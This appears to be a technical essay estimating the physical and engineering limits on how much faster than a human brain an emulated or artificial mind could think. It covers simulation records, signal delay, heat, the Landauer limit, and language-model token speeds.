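Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, describe similar limits on ordinary computers. The microcircuit runs in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so at 100 times real time each step has to finish within a microsecond. A message takes about half a microsecond to cross a modern network link and five microseconds to cross an older one. On a graphics processor, starting each small program also takes at least 2.5 microseconds. One widely used simulator starts four of these programs per step, which limits it to about ten times real time however fast the chip calculates.

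A larger network can use more processors before reaching this point. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of nodes for their whole-brain network, from 4,608 to 18,432, it ran almost four times as fast. Their network of half the brain sped up nearly as much when they went from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes, but doubling the nodes again made it only about one and a half times as fast, because the processors no longer had enough calculation to do while messages were in transit.

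### Hanson's top cheap speed

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about a society of emulations, estimates how fast an emulation could run before its cost starts rising faster than its speed. Cost stays roughly proportional to speed as long as spreading the emulation's neurons over more processors makes it run faster. Hanson calls the highest speed at which this nearly holds the "top cheap speed". He thinks it is probably at least a million times human speed, though he expects most emulations to run at about a thousand times human speed.

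Below human speed, the cost of running an emulation also falls in proportion to its speed, until memory becomes the main expense and slowing down further saves little. AI Impacts reports that Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest worthwhile speed is one ten-billionth of human speed, at which an emulation would do about a year of thinking in the age of the universe.

The calculation for the upper end is in a chapter called *Scales*. A real neuron seems to need at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If a parallel program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 of these switching cycles, then:

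k = 20 milliseconds / (10,000 × 1.5 picoseconds) ≈ 1,300,000

Hanson rounds this to a million. His estimate applies only if energy and cooling are cheap enough for such fast circuits to be profitable. All three numbers in the calculation are open to question.

A neuron takes 20 milliseconds to respond, but a simulation has to calculate its state much more often. The microcircuit benchmark uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds to get the timing of spikes right, so it updates each neuron 200 times in 20 milliseconds. If each update took the full 10,000 cycles, k would be about 6,700.

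The 1.5 picoseconds is the time a single very fast circuit takes to switch. A processor's clock cycle must be long enough for signals to pass through many switches in a row. The chips in Schöfmann and colleagues' experiment run at 1.85 GHz, or 540 picoseconds per cycle. With that cycle time and Hanson's other numbers, k would be 3,700.

The figure of 10,000 cycles is the least certain of the three. Hanson argues only that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles, and offers no program that does the job. The microcircuit record allows a rough check. At 22.7 times real time, each step took 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,100 clock cycles, so 20 milliseconds of biological time took about 1.6 million cycles. That is 160 times Hanson's figure, and the simulation used one of the simplest neuron models in use.

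| Change to Hanson's calculation | Resulting k |
|---|---|
| None | 1,300,000 |
| 10,000 cycles pay for only one 0.1-millisecond step | 6,700 |
| Clock of 1.85 GHz instead of 1.5-picosecond switching | 3,700 |
| 1.6 million cycles instead of 10,000 | 8,200 |
| Both the 1.85 GHz clock and 1.6 million cycles | 23 |

The last row matches the record because it uses that experiment's figures. It also shows that the gap between the record and Hanson's estimate comes from a factor of 360 in clock speed and a factor of 160 in the number of cycles.

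Better machines could probably reduce the second factor. Each core in the experiment handled about 13 neurons, and a purpose-built chip might have a core for every neuron. Hanson's allowance would give such a core 50 cycles per step. A neuron in the microcircuit receives only about one spike per step, so the arithmetic could well fit within that limit. Exchanging spikes with tens of thousands of other cores in 50 cycles would be much harder, since an IPU core needs six cycles just to read from its own memory. Hanson's method therefore seems to give a million-fold speed-up when communication takes almost no time and the clock runs hundreds of times faster than those in use. At ordinary clock rates, it supports a speed-up in the thousands at best.

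### What simulations have achieved

Researchers who simulate brain tissue report a simulation's speed as the physical time it takes divided by the biological time it covers. The table gives the inverse of this ratio, which corresponds to k. Every row except BrainScaleS describes a simulation of the full microcircuit.

| Computer | Year | Speed relative to living tissue |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, a machine built to simulate neurons | 2018 | 0.05 |
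| SpiNNaker with improved software | 2019 | 1 |
| One graphics card (Titan RTX) | 2021 | 1.4 |
| Two servers with ordinary processors | 2022 | 1.9 |
| IBM INC-3000, using reprogrammable chips | 2022 | 4 |
| One graphics card (RTX 4090) | 2023 | 3.7 |
| neuroAIx, using 35 boards with reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 20 |
| Four Graphcore IPUs | 2026 | 22.7 |
| BrainScaleS, using analogue circuits (reduced network) | 2025 | 10,000 |

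When the microcircuit model appeared in 2014, a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second of it. Some of the progress since then came from software alone. SpiNNaker's designers intended it for time steps of 1 millisecond, and at first it ran 20 times slower than real time when using steps of 0.1 milliseconds. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reported real-time speed on the same type of chip, achieved largely by dividing the work on synapses differently. Record speeds have risen more slowly in recent years, and the 2026 record is only 11 per cent faster than the one from 2023.

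Researchers are aiming to simulate brain activity at 100 times real time because learning in the brain takes hours or days. At 22.7 times real time, a day of activity still takes about an hour to simulate. Senk and colleagues point out that running many simulations side by side often doesn't help, because a researcher needs the result of one to decide what to try next. They think special-purpose chips could plausibly reach 100 times real time, but expect ordinary processors and graphics cards to have trouble reaching even 10 times without better algorithms.

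All these digital results are for a network about a millionth the size of a human brain. The microcircuit has no body or senses, and random or constant background input stands in for the rest of the brain. Schöfmann and colleagues checked their simulation against an established simulator by comparing firing rates, the irregularity of spikes and the correlations between neurons. The match is good evidence that a computer can run the activity of cortical tissue at more than 20 times its natural speed without distorting its statistics, but it isn't evidence of thinking at that speed, because nobody claims that the microcircuit thinks.

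BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, runs 10,000 times faster than real time because each neuron has its own analogue circuit, whose voltage changes continuously like a neuron's instead of being calculated in steps. A leak that takes 10 milliseconds in the brain takes one microsecond on the chip. This is the closest anyone has come to the speed-ups that Bostrom writes about, and it shows that a physical device can reproduce the dynamics of neurons at that pace. But only a reduced version of the microcircuit fits on the system so far. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2, has 131,072 synapses per chip, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full microcircuit would need more than 2,000 chips. A human brain with 10^14 synapses would need about 760 million.

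Connecting that many chips would also be a problem. The shortest delay between neurons in the microcircuit is 0.1 milliseconds, which becomes 10 nanoseconds at this speed. A digital simulation can pause until a late spike arrives, but an analogue circuit keeps running, so the spike reaches the neuron at the wrong time and changes the neuron's behaviour.

*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) suggests that larger networks should be easier to simulate for their size, because each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others. So far, larger networks have run much more slowly. Senk and colleagues describe a model of 32 visual areas in the macaque brain as far from running in real time. Schöfmann and colleagues note that such a model has at least ten times as many neurons as the microcircuit, which makes it hard to fit into the fast memory on their chips.

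Simulations on the scale of a whole human brain are recent. *CORTEX* (2024) stated that nobody had yet simulated the human cortex, cerebellum and thalamus together at full size. According to Feng and colleagues, the Digital Brain, from the same year, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. A 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had only 9 million neurons, but modelled each of them in more detail. Feng and colleagues' own network has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They measure its performance by its arithmetic rate and by how efficiently it uses additional nodes, neither of which gives a value of k. The faster-than-real-time results in the table all come from much smaller networks.

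These networks are also the size of a brain, but they don't copy any particular person's brain. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each small region has and how strongly the regions connect. The program draws the individual connections at random. They never change, because the researchers judged that too little is known about learning across the whole brain to include it. The program can therefore regenerate each synapse from the same random seed whenever a spike arrives, instead of storing it. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original amount in their test.

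The nearest thing to an emulation is a much smaller model of an entire fruit fly brain, which Shiu and colleagues built from a map of a real fly's connections. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as having about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. It has fewer synapses than the microcircuit and uses the same type of simple neuron, so it could probably run faster than real time on similar hardware.

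An emulation of a person could not use the random-seed method, because the particular connections are what make it a copy of that person. At seven bytes per synapse, storing them would take about 700 terabytes. The emulation would also have to keep changing them as it learned, which none of the record-setting microcircuit simulations had to do.

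## Limits from signal delay, energy and heat

A simulated brain that runs k times faster than the original must move its signals k times faster and carry out k times as many operations per second. The speed of light limits how far a signal can travel in the time available, and nearly every operation gives off heat that the machine must remove.

### Axons and wires

Axons carry spikes at between 0.5 and 120 metres per second, depending on the fibre. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. In *Scales*, Hanson compares the two:

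150,000,000 / 120 = 1.25 million

150,000,000 / 0.5 = 300 million

He estimates that the greatest possible speed-up is between one million and 300 million times, assuming that signal delay is the main obstacle and that the emulation's hardware is the size of a brain. Smaller hardware could run proportionally faster.

The low end of the range seems a better guide than the high end. An emulation has to keep all its signals in step, so its speedup is limited by the signals that can be sped up least, which are those on the fastest axons. The figure of 300 million would apply only to a brain wired entirely with the slowest fibres.

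Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and computer hardware, notes a related coincidence in his post *Brain Efficiency*. The fastest axons carry a signal about 10 centimetres in a millisecond, roughly the shortest interval between two spikes. A wire carries a signal about as far in a nanosecond, one cycle of a 1 GHz clock. A brain-sized machine could therefore do in a nanosecond what a brain does in a millisecond, a speed-up of a million, without being limited by signal delay in its wires.

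### How wide a fast mind can be

Bostrom uses signal speed to calculate how large a mind can be. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he supposes that a signal must travel between any two parts of the system and back within 10 milliseconds. This would limit a biological brain to 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet.

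Both figures match the volume of a sphere whose width is the distance a signal covers in 5 milliseconds, half the round-trip time. At 120 metres per second that distance is 0.6 metres, which gives a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. The electronic figure matches a sphere about 1,050 kilometres wide, which implies signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, close to their speed in optical fibre. At the full speed of light the sphere would be 1,500 kilometres wide, with a volume of 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres.

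A faster mind has less time for the round trip, so its hardware must be smaller:

maximum width = signal speed × 5 milliseconds / k

At k = 1,000,000, the round trip must take no more than 10 nanoseconds. The machine can then be up to about 1 metre wide if its signals travel at 70 per cent of light speed, or 1.5 metres if they travel at light speed. With Hanson's circuit boards, the limit is 75 centimetres. A machine 100 metres long could reach a k of about 10,000.

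The 10-millisecond allowance is Bostrom's round number, and the machine's maximum width is proportional to it. A spike moving at 120 metres per second would cross a brain 15 centimetres long and return in 2.5 milliseconds. A machine that matched this at k = 1,000,000 could be at most 26 centimetres wide. If the brain's long-distance signals mostly travel at 10 metres per second, the round trip takes 30 milliseconds and the machine could be up to three metres wide.

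The formula also counts only travel time. In a computer made of many processors, messages must pass through switches too, and a single hop across LineShine's network takes about a hundred times longer than the 10 nanoseconds available. A designer could shorten some delays by placing the parts that exchange the most signals close together, but the slowest signals would still limit the simulation's speed.

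### The least energy a thought could use

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. In December 2008, during an online debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain gives off around a million times as much heat per synaptic operation as the thermodynamic minimum for a one-bit operation. He concluded that speeding up a brain a million times would not require cooling it or using reversible or quantum computing. A million times as many operations per second, each using a millionth of the energy, would still draw about 20 watts.

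The minimum he refers to is the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin (unrelated to the speed-up factor k). At room temperature the limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Erasing a bit means setting it to zero whether it was a zero or a one, so two possible states of the machine become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't fall, so the surroundings must gain states by absorbing heat.

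Whether the brain uses a million times this minimum depends on how many synaptic events per second it runs on 20 watts. Estimates vary widely, so the table covers three rates.

| Synaptic events per second | Energy per event | Multiple of the limit for 1 bit | Multiple of the limit for 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2 × 10^-13 joules | 69 million | 4.3 million |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 joules | 6.9 million | 430,000 |
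| 10^16 | 2 × 10^-15 joules | 690,000 | 43,000 |

Yudkowsky's factor of a million corresponds to about 7 × 10^15 events per second, which is close to a 1989 estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that Anders Sandberg describes in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. Merkle calculated that a spike uses 5 × 10^-15 joules, or 1.7 million times the Landauer limit, to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next. At 10 watts, the brain could make 2 × 10^15 such jumps per second, which he took to be about the number of synaptic operations per second.

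The last column of the table treats a synaptic event as closer to multiplying two numbers than to changing one bit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) calculates that multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not erase more than 16 bits. On that basis, Yudkowsky's factor is too high for two of the three rates, but the brain still uses tens of thousands to millions of times the minimum energy.

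An actual machine may use much more energy than the minimum. If it used as much energy per event as the brain does, it would need 20 megawatts at k = 1,000,000. A subjective year would still take about 175 kilowatt-hours, as it does for the brain, but the machine would use that energy in 32 seconds.

Conventional computers would need far more energy, because they keep most of their data away from the processor. Cannell estimates that a graphics processor (GPU) reading a brain's worth of synapses from memory 3 centimetres away would use almost 3 kilojoules on each pass. At 100 passes per second, which he treats as ordinary brain speed, the GPU would draw about 300 kilowatts. At k = 1,000,000, it would draw about 300 gigawatts, roughly the output of 300 large nuclear reactors.

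The brain avoids this energy use by storing the strength of each synapse in the synapse itself. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel long distances, which Cannell estimates cuts the energy needed by a factor of about 10,000. A machine with the same layout would need about 30 megawatts to send these outputs at k = 1,000,000.

### The dispute over brain efficiency

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell argues that the brain is already nearly as efficient as a conventional computer could be, and that the simple Landauer figure leaves out most of the energy a working computer must use. He rejects the claim that engineers have a factor of a million to gain. He quotes a 2021 version of that claim, in which Yudkowsky says the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out to be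 ready for the next spike.

Switches need more energy than the Landauer limit partly so that they work reliably. Heat makes atoms and electrons jostle, which can flip a switch by accident unless enough energy holds it in place. Cannell measures this energy in electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. A switch would fail 49 per cent of the time at 0.02 eV, which is roughly the Landauer limit, and 1 per cent of the time at 0.1 eV. A processor with billions of switches needs about 1 eV per switch, around 50 times the limit.

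Sending signals along wires takes even more energy. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and argues that moving a signal through each tile takes at least the energy needed for one reliable bit. This gives a minimum of about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) to send one bit along a millimetre of wire, or about 10 femtojoules with weaker signals and heavy error correction. Real chips use about that much. The same rule gives between 0.1 and 1 watt for the brain's wiring.

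Cannell estimates that the synapses add a similar amount, another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. He thinks the more precise ones multiply to about 8 bits of accuracy by letting many charged particles through, much as a pollster gets a more precise answer by asking more people. Eight-bit accuracy takes about 100,000 particles at roughly 0.1 eV each.

His minimum is therefore at most about 2 watts, and he puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts. If he is right, an engineer could cut the energy needed for the brain's operations by a factor of perhaps ten, but not a million.

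Cannell also applies this to speed. He takes the brain's basic rate to be 1 kHz, so a version running at 1 MHz (k = 1,000) would use 10 kilowatts and one running at 1 GHz (k = 1,000,000) would use 10 megawatts. He divides these figures by a surface area of 0.01 square metres, which gives a million and a billion watts per square metre. He compares the slower version to the GPUs of 2021 and says the faster one would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

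The surface area he uses is too small. A sphere with the volume he gives for the brain, 1,000 cubic centimetres, has a surface of about 0.05 square metres, so both results should be a fifth as large. The faster version would still give off three times as much power per square metre as the sun's surface, which gives off about 63 million watts per square metre. His temperatures also assume that the machine loses heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools a brain and moving air or liquid cools a chip.

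Even on Cannell's figures, a brain-like machine could run a thousand times faster than a person and be no harder to cool than a graphics card. He also calculates that electronic circuits running at the very low voltages neurons use could switch about a thousand times faster than neurons. He mainly argues that speed uses energy that could otherwise support more memory. He writes that a mind with a small, fast memory is less capable than one with a huge, slow memory, and he thinks this is why brains evolved to be slow.

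DaemonicSigil replies that the laws of thermodynamics do not require any of the extra energy losses. A reliable switch does need plenty of energy to hold its state, but a circuit can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only the Landauer amount has to become heat. A synapse multiplies using charged particles, but a digital circuit could do the same job with less than 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV on Cannell's account. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

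Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which, like brains, turn all of a signal's energy into heat. He accepted that he should have said so more consistently. He considers circuits that recover the energy a different and unproven technology.

The argument over wires continued in a contest for the best technical arguments about Cannell's claims. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports that four people won $150 each, partly paid by Cannell. One winner, Steven Byrnes, rejected modelling a wire as a row of separate tiles. He explained that a signal crosses a wire a tenth of a millimetre long so quickly that the voltage rises along the whole length at once. The parts of the wire never hold different bits, so nothing is erased as the signal passes and the Landauer limit doesn't apply.

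Following a suggestion by Ege Erdil, another contestant tested Cannell's minimum against a real cable, a rigid coaxial one 100 metres long that carries a 1-watt signal at 5 GHz. The cable turns a little over nine-tenths of the signal into heat. Given its thermal noise, it could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second, so each bit loses about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure of 10 femtojoules.

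The contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, became much more sceptical and judged the tile model probably invalid. The cable seems to refute the model as a law of physics, but it does not show that chips could do as well, because a coaxial cable is far too thick to fit on a chip. The contestant attributed the 10 to 100 femtojoules that wires on chips typically use to engineering constraints.

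Cannell therefore appears to be wrong about the physics but roughly right about the machines people know how to build. His objection also exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's 2008 claim. To run at a million times human speed on 20 watts, a machine would have to work at about the Landauer limit, which means recovering nearly all the energy in its signals. Cannell counts that as reversible computing, which Yudkowsky had said wouldn't be necessary.

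### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing information. Suppose a computer adds two numbers, a and b, and keeps only the sum. The sum isn't enough to recover a and b, so information has been lost and the computer must give off heat. If the computer keeps both a and the sum, it can recover b by subtraction, and the step has no minimum energy requirement.

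A long calculation done this way would fill the memory with intermediate results. The usual remedy is to copy the final answer elsewhere and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. This takes extra steps and extra memory.

Reversible computing saves less energy at higher speeds. In the best-understood electronic designs, charge flows gradually in and out of each circuit, and the faster it flows, the more energy each operation loses. A machine running ten times faster loses about ten times as much energy per operation and performs ten times as many operations per second, so it produces about a hundred times as much heat per second.

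Cannell points out that light can carry signals with very little loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times that of the electrons in a wire, so optical parts are too bulky for the short connections inside a chip. He also considers superconducting wires, which have no electrical resistance, impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil disagrees, because some superconductors work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen and a computer could be cooled that far. A bulky machine would still be a poor choice for a mind that has to fit within a metre.

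### More heat from a smaller machine

Signal delay and heat are harder to deal with together than separately. As k rises, the machine's maximum width falls in proportion to 1/k, so its surface area falls in proportion to 1/k². If each operation uses a fixed amount of energy, power rises in proportion to k, so the heat that must leave through each square metre of surface rises in proportion to k³.

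The figures in the table are for a hypothetical spherical machine that uses as much energy per event as the brain. Its signals travel at 70 per cent of light speed and complete a round trip in 10/k milliseconds.

| Speed-up factor k | Maximum width | Power | Heat per square metre of surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 metres | 200 kilowatts | 6 watts |
| 100,000 | 10 metres | 2 megawatts | 6 kilowatts |
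| 1,000,000 | 1 metre | 20 megawatts | 6 megawatts |
| 10,000,000 | 10 centimetres | 200 megawatts | 6 gigawatts |

Up to about k = 100,000, cooling the surface looks manageable. At 1,000,000 it becomes a serious problem, because the sphere's entire surface would have to shed about seven times as much heat per square metre as the main chip of an H100. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its main chip has an area of about 8 square centimetres, which makes nearly 0.9 megawatts per square metre. In laboratory tests, water flowing through very fine channels in silicon has removed nearly 8 megawatts per square metre, though only from a chip about a centimetre wide. At k = 10,000,000 the sphere would have to shed a hundred times as much heat per square metre as the surface of the sun does.

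The maximum speed grows with the cube root of the heat a machine can lose per square metre, so a large change in cooling makes a much smaller change in speed. A machine that could lose just 1 megawatt per square metre could still run at about k = 540,000. Cooling a thousand times better would allow only a tenfold increase in speed.

A mind at k = 10,000 can be 100 metres wide, but at k = 1,000,000 signals would take too long to cross a brain the size of a factory. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected that the brain's efficiency hardly matters, since a superintelligence could build a brain that large. That is a good answer if the aim is a larger mind, more minds, or a mind at k = 10,000, but not if the aim is a mind at k = 1,000,000.

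A better approach is to cool the machine from the inside, as blood cools the brain. Twenty megawatts in a sphere one metre wide is about 38 watts per cubic centimetre, less than half the power density in the core of a typical water-cooled nuclear reactor. About 120 litres of water per second could carry the heat away while warming by 40 degrees. If channels took up a fifth of the sphere's cross-section, the water would have to flow at a little under a metre per second, which is practical.

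The cube law also applies to internal cooling, because the water still has to enter and leave through the surface. At k = 10,000,000 it would need to flow at about 760 metres per second, faster than a typical pistol bullet. Supplying electricity is also difficult. Chips run at about 1 volt, so 20 megawatts would require a current of about 20 million amperes. The power would have to enter at a much higher voltage, and the converters would take up space inside the sphere along with the water channels.

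Reducing the energy per operation helps in the same limited way as better cooling. If Cannell's practical minimum is right and this energy can fall tenfold, k can roughly double for the same heat per square metre. A thousandfold reduction would let k rise tenfold. A machine at the Landauer limit, with 10^15 events per second at normal speed and 16 bit erasures per event, would need only 46 watts at k = 1,000,000. It could reach about k = 75,000,000 before its surface had to lose 6 megawatts per square metre.

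The cube law may be slightly too pessimistic, since it assumes that an operation uses the same energy in a machine of any size. If most of the energy goes into wires, as Cannell believes, then a machine half as wide has wires half as long and uses about half as much energy per operation. The heat per square metre would then rise as k² instead of k³. Raising the speedup from one million to ten million would multiply the heat per square metre by 100 instead of 1,000, but the machine's surface would still give off ten times as much heat per square metre as the sun's.

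### Laws of physics and limits of engineering

No known law of physics rules out a mind at k = 1,000,000. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the maximum k depends on how small the hardware can be. With Bostrom's allowance for the round trip, a machine as wide as a brain, about 13 centimetres, could reach a k of roughly ten million if its signals travelled at light speed. Cannell estimates that, ignoring cooling and maintenance, the brain is probably about ten times wider than its synapses and wiring need, and at most a hundred times wider. Shrinking the hardware that far would raise the maximum k to about a hundred million, or at most a billion.

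Quantum mechanics limits how fast a switch can work. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a completely different state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. For an energy of 1 eV this is about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), or about 1/1,500 of the switching time in Hanson's estimate of top cheap speed. With a switching time of one femtosecond and the same 10,000 cycles per neuron firing, his calculation gives a k of about two billion. Signal delay would limit a brain-sized machine to a much lower k.

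The Landauer limit sets the least heat a machine can produce when it erases information, so the maximum speed of such a machine depends on how well engineers can cool it. The limit sets no maximum speed for a reversible machine, which erases no information.

The website of If Anyone Builds It states that the laws of physics permit minds that think "tens of thousands (if not millions or billions)" of times faster than humans. Delay and heat don't seem to rule out a speedup of tens of thousands. A speedup of millions would require a compact machine with either excellent internal cooling or operations that use much less energy than the brain's. At a billion times human speed, the mind would have to fit into a sphere 1.5 millimetres wide. Even at the Landauer limit, it would use 46 kilowatts and have to shed about 6.5 gigawatts per square metre of its surface. The claim about billions is therefore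 true only in the sense that nobody has shown such a speedup to be impossible. It seems to depend on reversible computing or on a mind that can tolerate longer signal delays between its distant parts.

At k = 1,000, physics is hardly an obstacle. The machine could be a kilometre wide, and with the brain's energy efficiency it would need only 20 kilowatts. But Cannell estimates that a conventional computer that fetched every synapse from separate memory would need 300 megawatts to run one mind at that speed, as much as a small city uses.

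## How fast current AI systems think

No one has an emulation of a person whose speed can be measured, but companies publish how fast their AI systems run. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate new text. They aren't copies of a brain, so any comparison of their speed with a person's has to be made for a specific task.

### One token at a time

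A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, often about a hundred. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by the model's weights, which are large tables of stored numbers, and cannot start until the layer before it has finished. After the last layer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 500-token answer from a model with 100 layers therefore takes 50,000 layer calculations, one after another.

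A language model reads much faster than it writes because all the tokens of a user's question are available from the start, so the model can process them in parallel.

Each new token also requires the processor to fetch the weights from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for a model that runs on one GPU and handles short texts. The time per token is the larger of these two:

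fetching time = size of the weights / memory speed

arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights × number of users / arithmetic speed

Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, stored here at one byte each. An H100 chip can fetch at most 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so fetching the weights for each token takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip could use the same weights for about 300 users at once in the same time. This would raise its total output from 47 tokens per second to about 14,000, but each user would still get 47.

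### Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens per second

In January 2024, Erdil backed his objection to clock rates with a similar calculation in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He considered the A100, an Nvidia GPU with a clock rate of 1.41 GHz. Even the smallest multiplication of two tables of numbers takes about 4.5 microseconds on this chip, or 6,300 clock cycles, because of delays in fetching data and starting the program. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model had about 100 layers, each with at least two of these multiplications in sequence, so:

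100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

At that rate, one token takes 28 million clock cycles.

Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. He also argued that a brain has enough computing capacity to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, since it may do the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second and a model needs between 10^11 and 10^12 per token.

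He is right about clock rates, but the argument from capacity is weaker. A person can't use the brain's spare capacity to write a thousand words per second, so the models were already faster at producing text.

The rate of 50 tokens per second is also an estimate for efficient hardware use, not a physical limit. If each of the 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model would produce about 1,100 per second. A company could approach that speed by splitting every multiplication among many chips, but the chips would be idle more of the time.

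### A circuit for every weight

The engineer's design from the same discussion gives every connection its own multiplying circuit. He expected each layer to run about a million times faster than a layer of neurons, for which he allowed a millisecond. He cited a rumour that one copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, ran on 128 H100s. His design would need about 2,400 times as much silicon as that, even though it was for a smaller model.

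Erdil answered that light would take too long to cross a chip this large. He imagined a chip with 10^15 multiplying circuits, which would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole chip could run at only about 300 kHz, or 300 times the engineer's rate for the brain. The engineer replied that the machine would consist of thousands of separate chips joined by optical links, with a group of chips for each layer. Erdil thought the delays between chips would slow down each token in much the same way.

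The engineer's layout helps because a signal crosses only one layer's chips at a time. If Erdil's two square kilometres held 100 layers, each would be about 140 metres wide, and light would cross it in half a microsecond. A layer could then run about 2,000 times faster than the engineer's layer of neurons. In the engineer's own 175-billion-connection design, each layer would be less than two metres wide, and the limit would be a speed-up of about 170,000 times. Light delay seems to rule out a million-fold speed-up for such a flat layout, but still allows a very large one. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances, if the heat could escape.

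The engineer did not expect anyone to build such a machine soon, because slower chips shared between users earn more for the same silicon and power. He also thought the models of early 2024 would go badly wrong within minutes at any speed.

Gwern is more optimistic in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*. He suggests building a model's weights permanently into a chip, raising clock rates and improving cooling. One programming task took about 1.5 seconds on fast hardware, and he says he would not be surprised if a combination of improvements cut that to 10 milliseconds. But several of his improvements shrink the model or shorten its reasoning, so only part of that 150-fold gain would come from running the same model faster.

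### What speed costs

On ordinary hardware, a company can speed up a model by splitting each layer among several GPUs, so that each one has fewer weights to fetch. The GPUs must then combine their results about four times per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which makes 320 exchanges per token. With G GPUs, Erdil's simplified formula gives:

time per token = 320 × 2 microseconds × (√G − 1) + 21 milliseconds / G

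| GPUs | Time exchanging results | Time fetching weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 21 ms | 47 |
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 5.3 ms | 170 |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 1.3 ms | 310 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.3 ms | 210 |

Beyond about 16 GPUs, the extra communication takes more time than the faster fetching saves. With 16 GPUs, each token needs about two and a half times as much GPU time as it would on a single GPU, provided there are enough users to keep them busy. If communication took no time, a company could keep quadrupling the speed each time it doubled the cost per token.

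Erdil's full model includes further delays and gives lower maximum speeds for H100s. In this model, Llama 3 70B reaches 189 tokens per second with 24 GPUs, and GPT-4 reaches 106 with 460 GPUs.

Those maximums assume speculative decoding, which reduces the number of sequential steps. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in a single pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. If the draft has five tokens and each has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, a pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. The rule for accepting tokens makes every possible text exactly as likely as if the large model worked alone. Erdil estimates that the technique can roughly halve the time per token.

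Diffusion language models reduce the number of sequential steps in a different way. They start with a rough version of a whole passage and revise many of its tokens in parallel over several rounds. If 50 rounds were enough for a 1,000-token passage, the model would need 50 sequential passes instead of 1,000, though each pass would require more computation.

Larger models are slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Faster memory does not bring a proportional gain in speed. Groq's chips can fetch data about 24 times faster than Nvidia's H100, but in Erdil's 2024 data Groq's service was only two to three times faster than the fastest service using Nvidia chips.

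### Output speeds in 2025 and 2026

Specialised hardware has gone well beyond Erdil's maximum speeds for the H100. In May 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 2,522 tokens per second for a single user on Cerebras hardware, compared with 1,038 on eight of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate, with memory spread among the processors so that data travels a shorter distance.

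Some much larger models now run at speeds similar to the Nvidia result. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 981 tokens per second. Such speeds may not require special chips. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reports that Xiaomi claims more than 1,000 tokens per second for its own trillion-weight model on a standard eight-GPU server.

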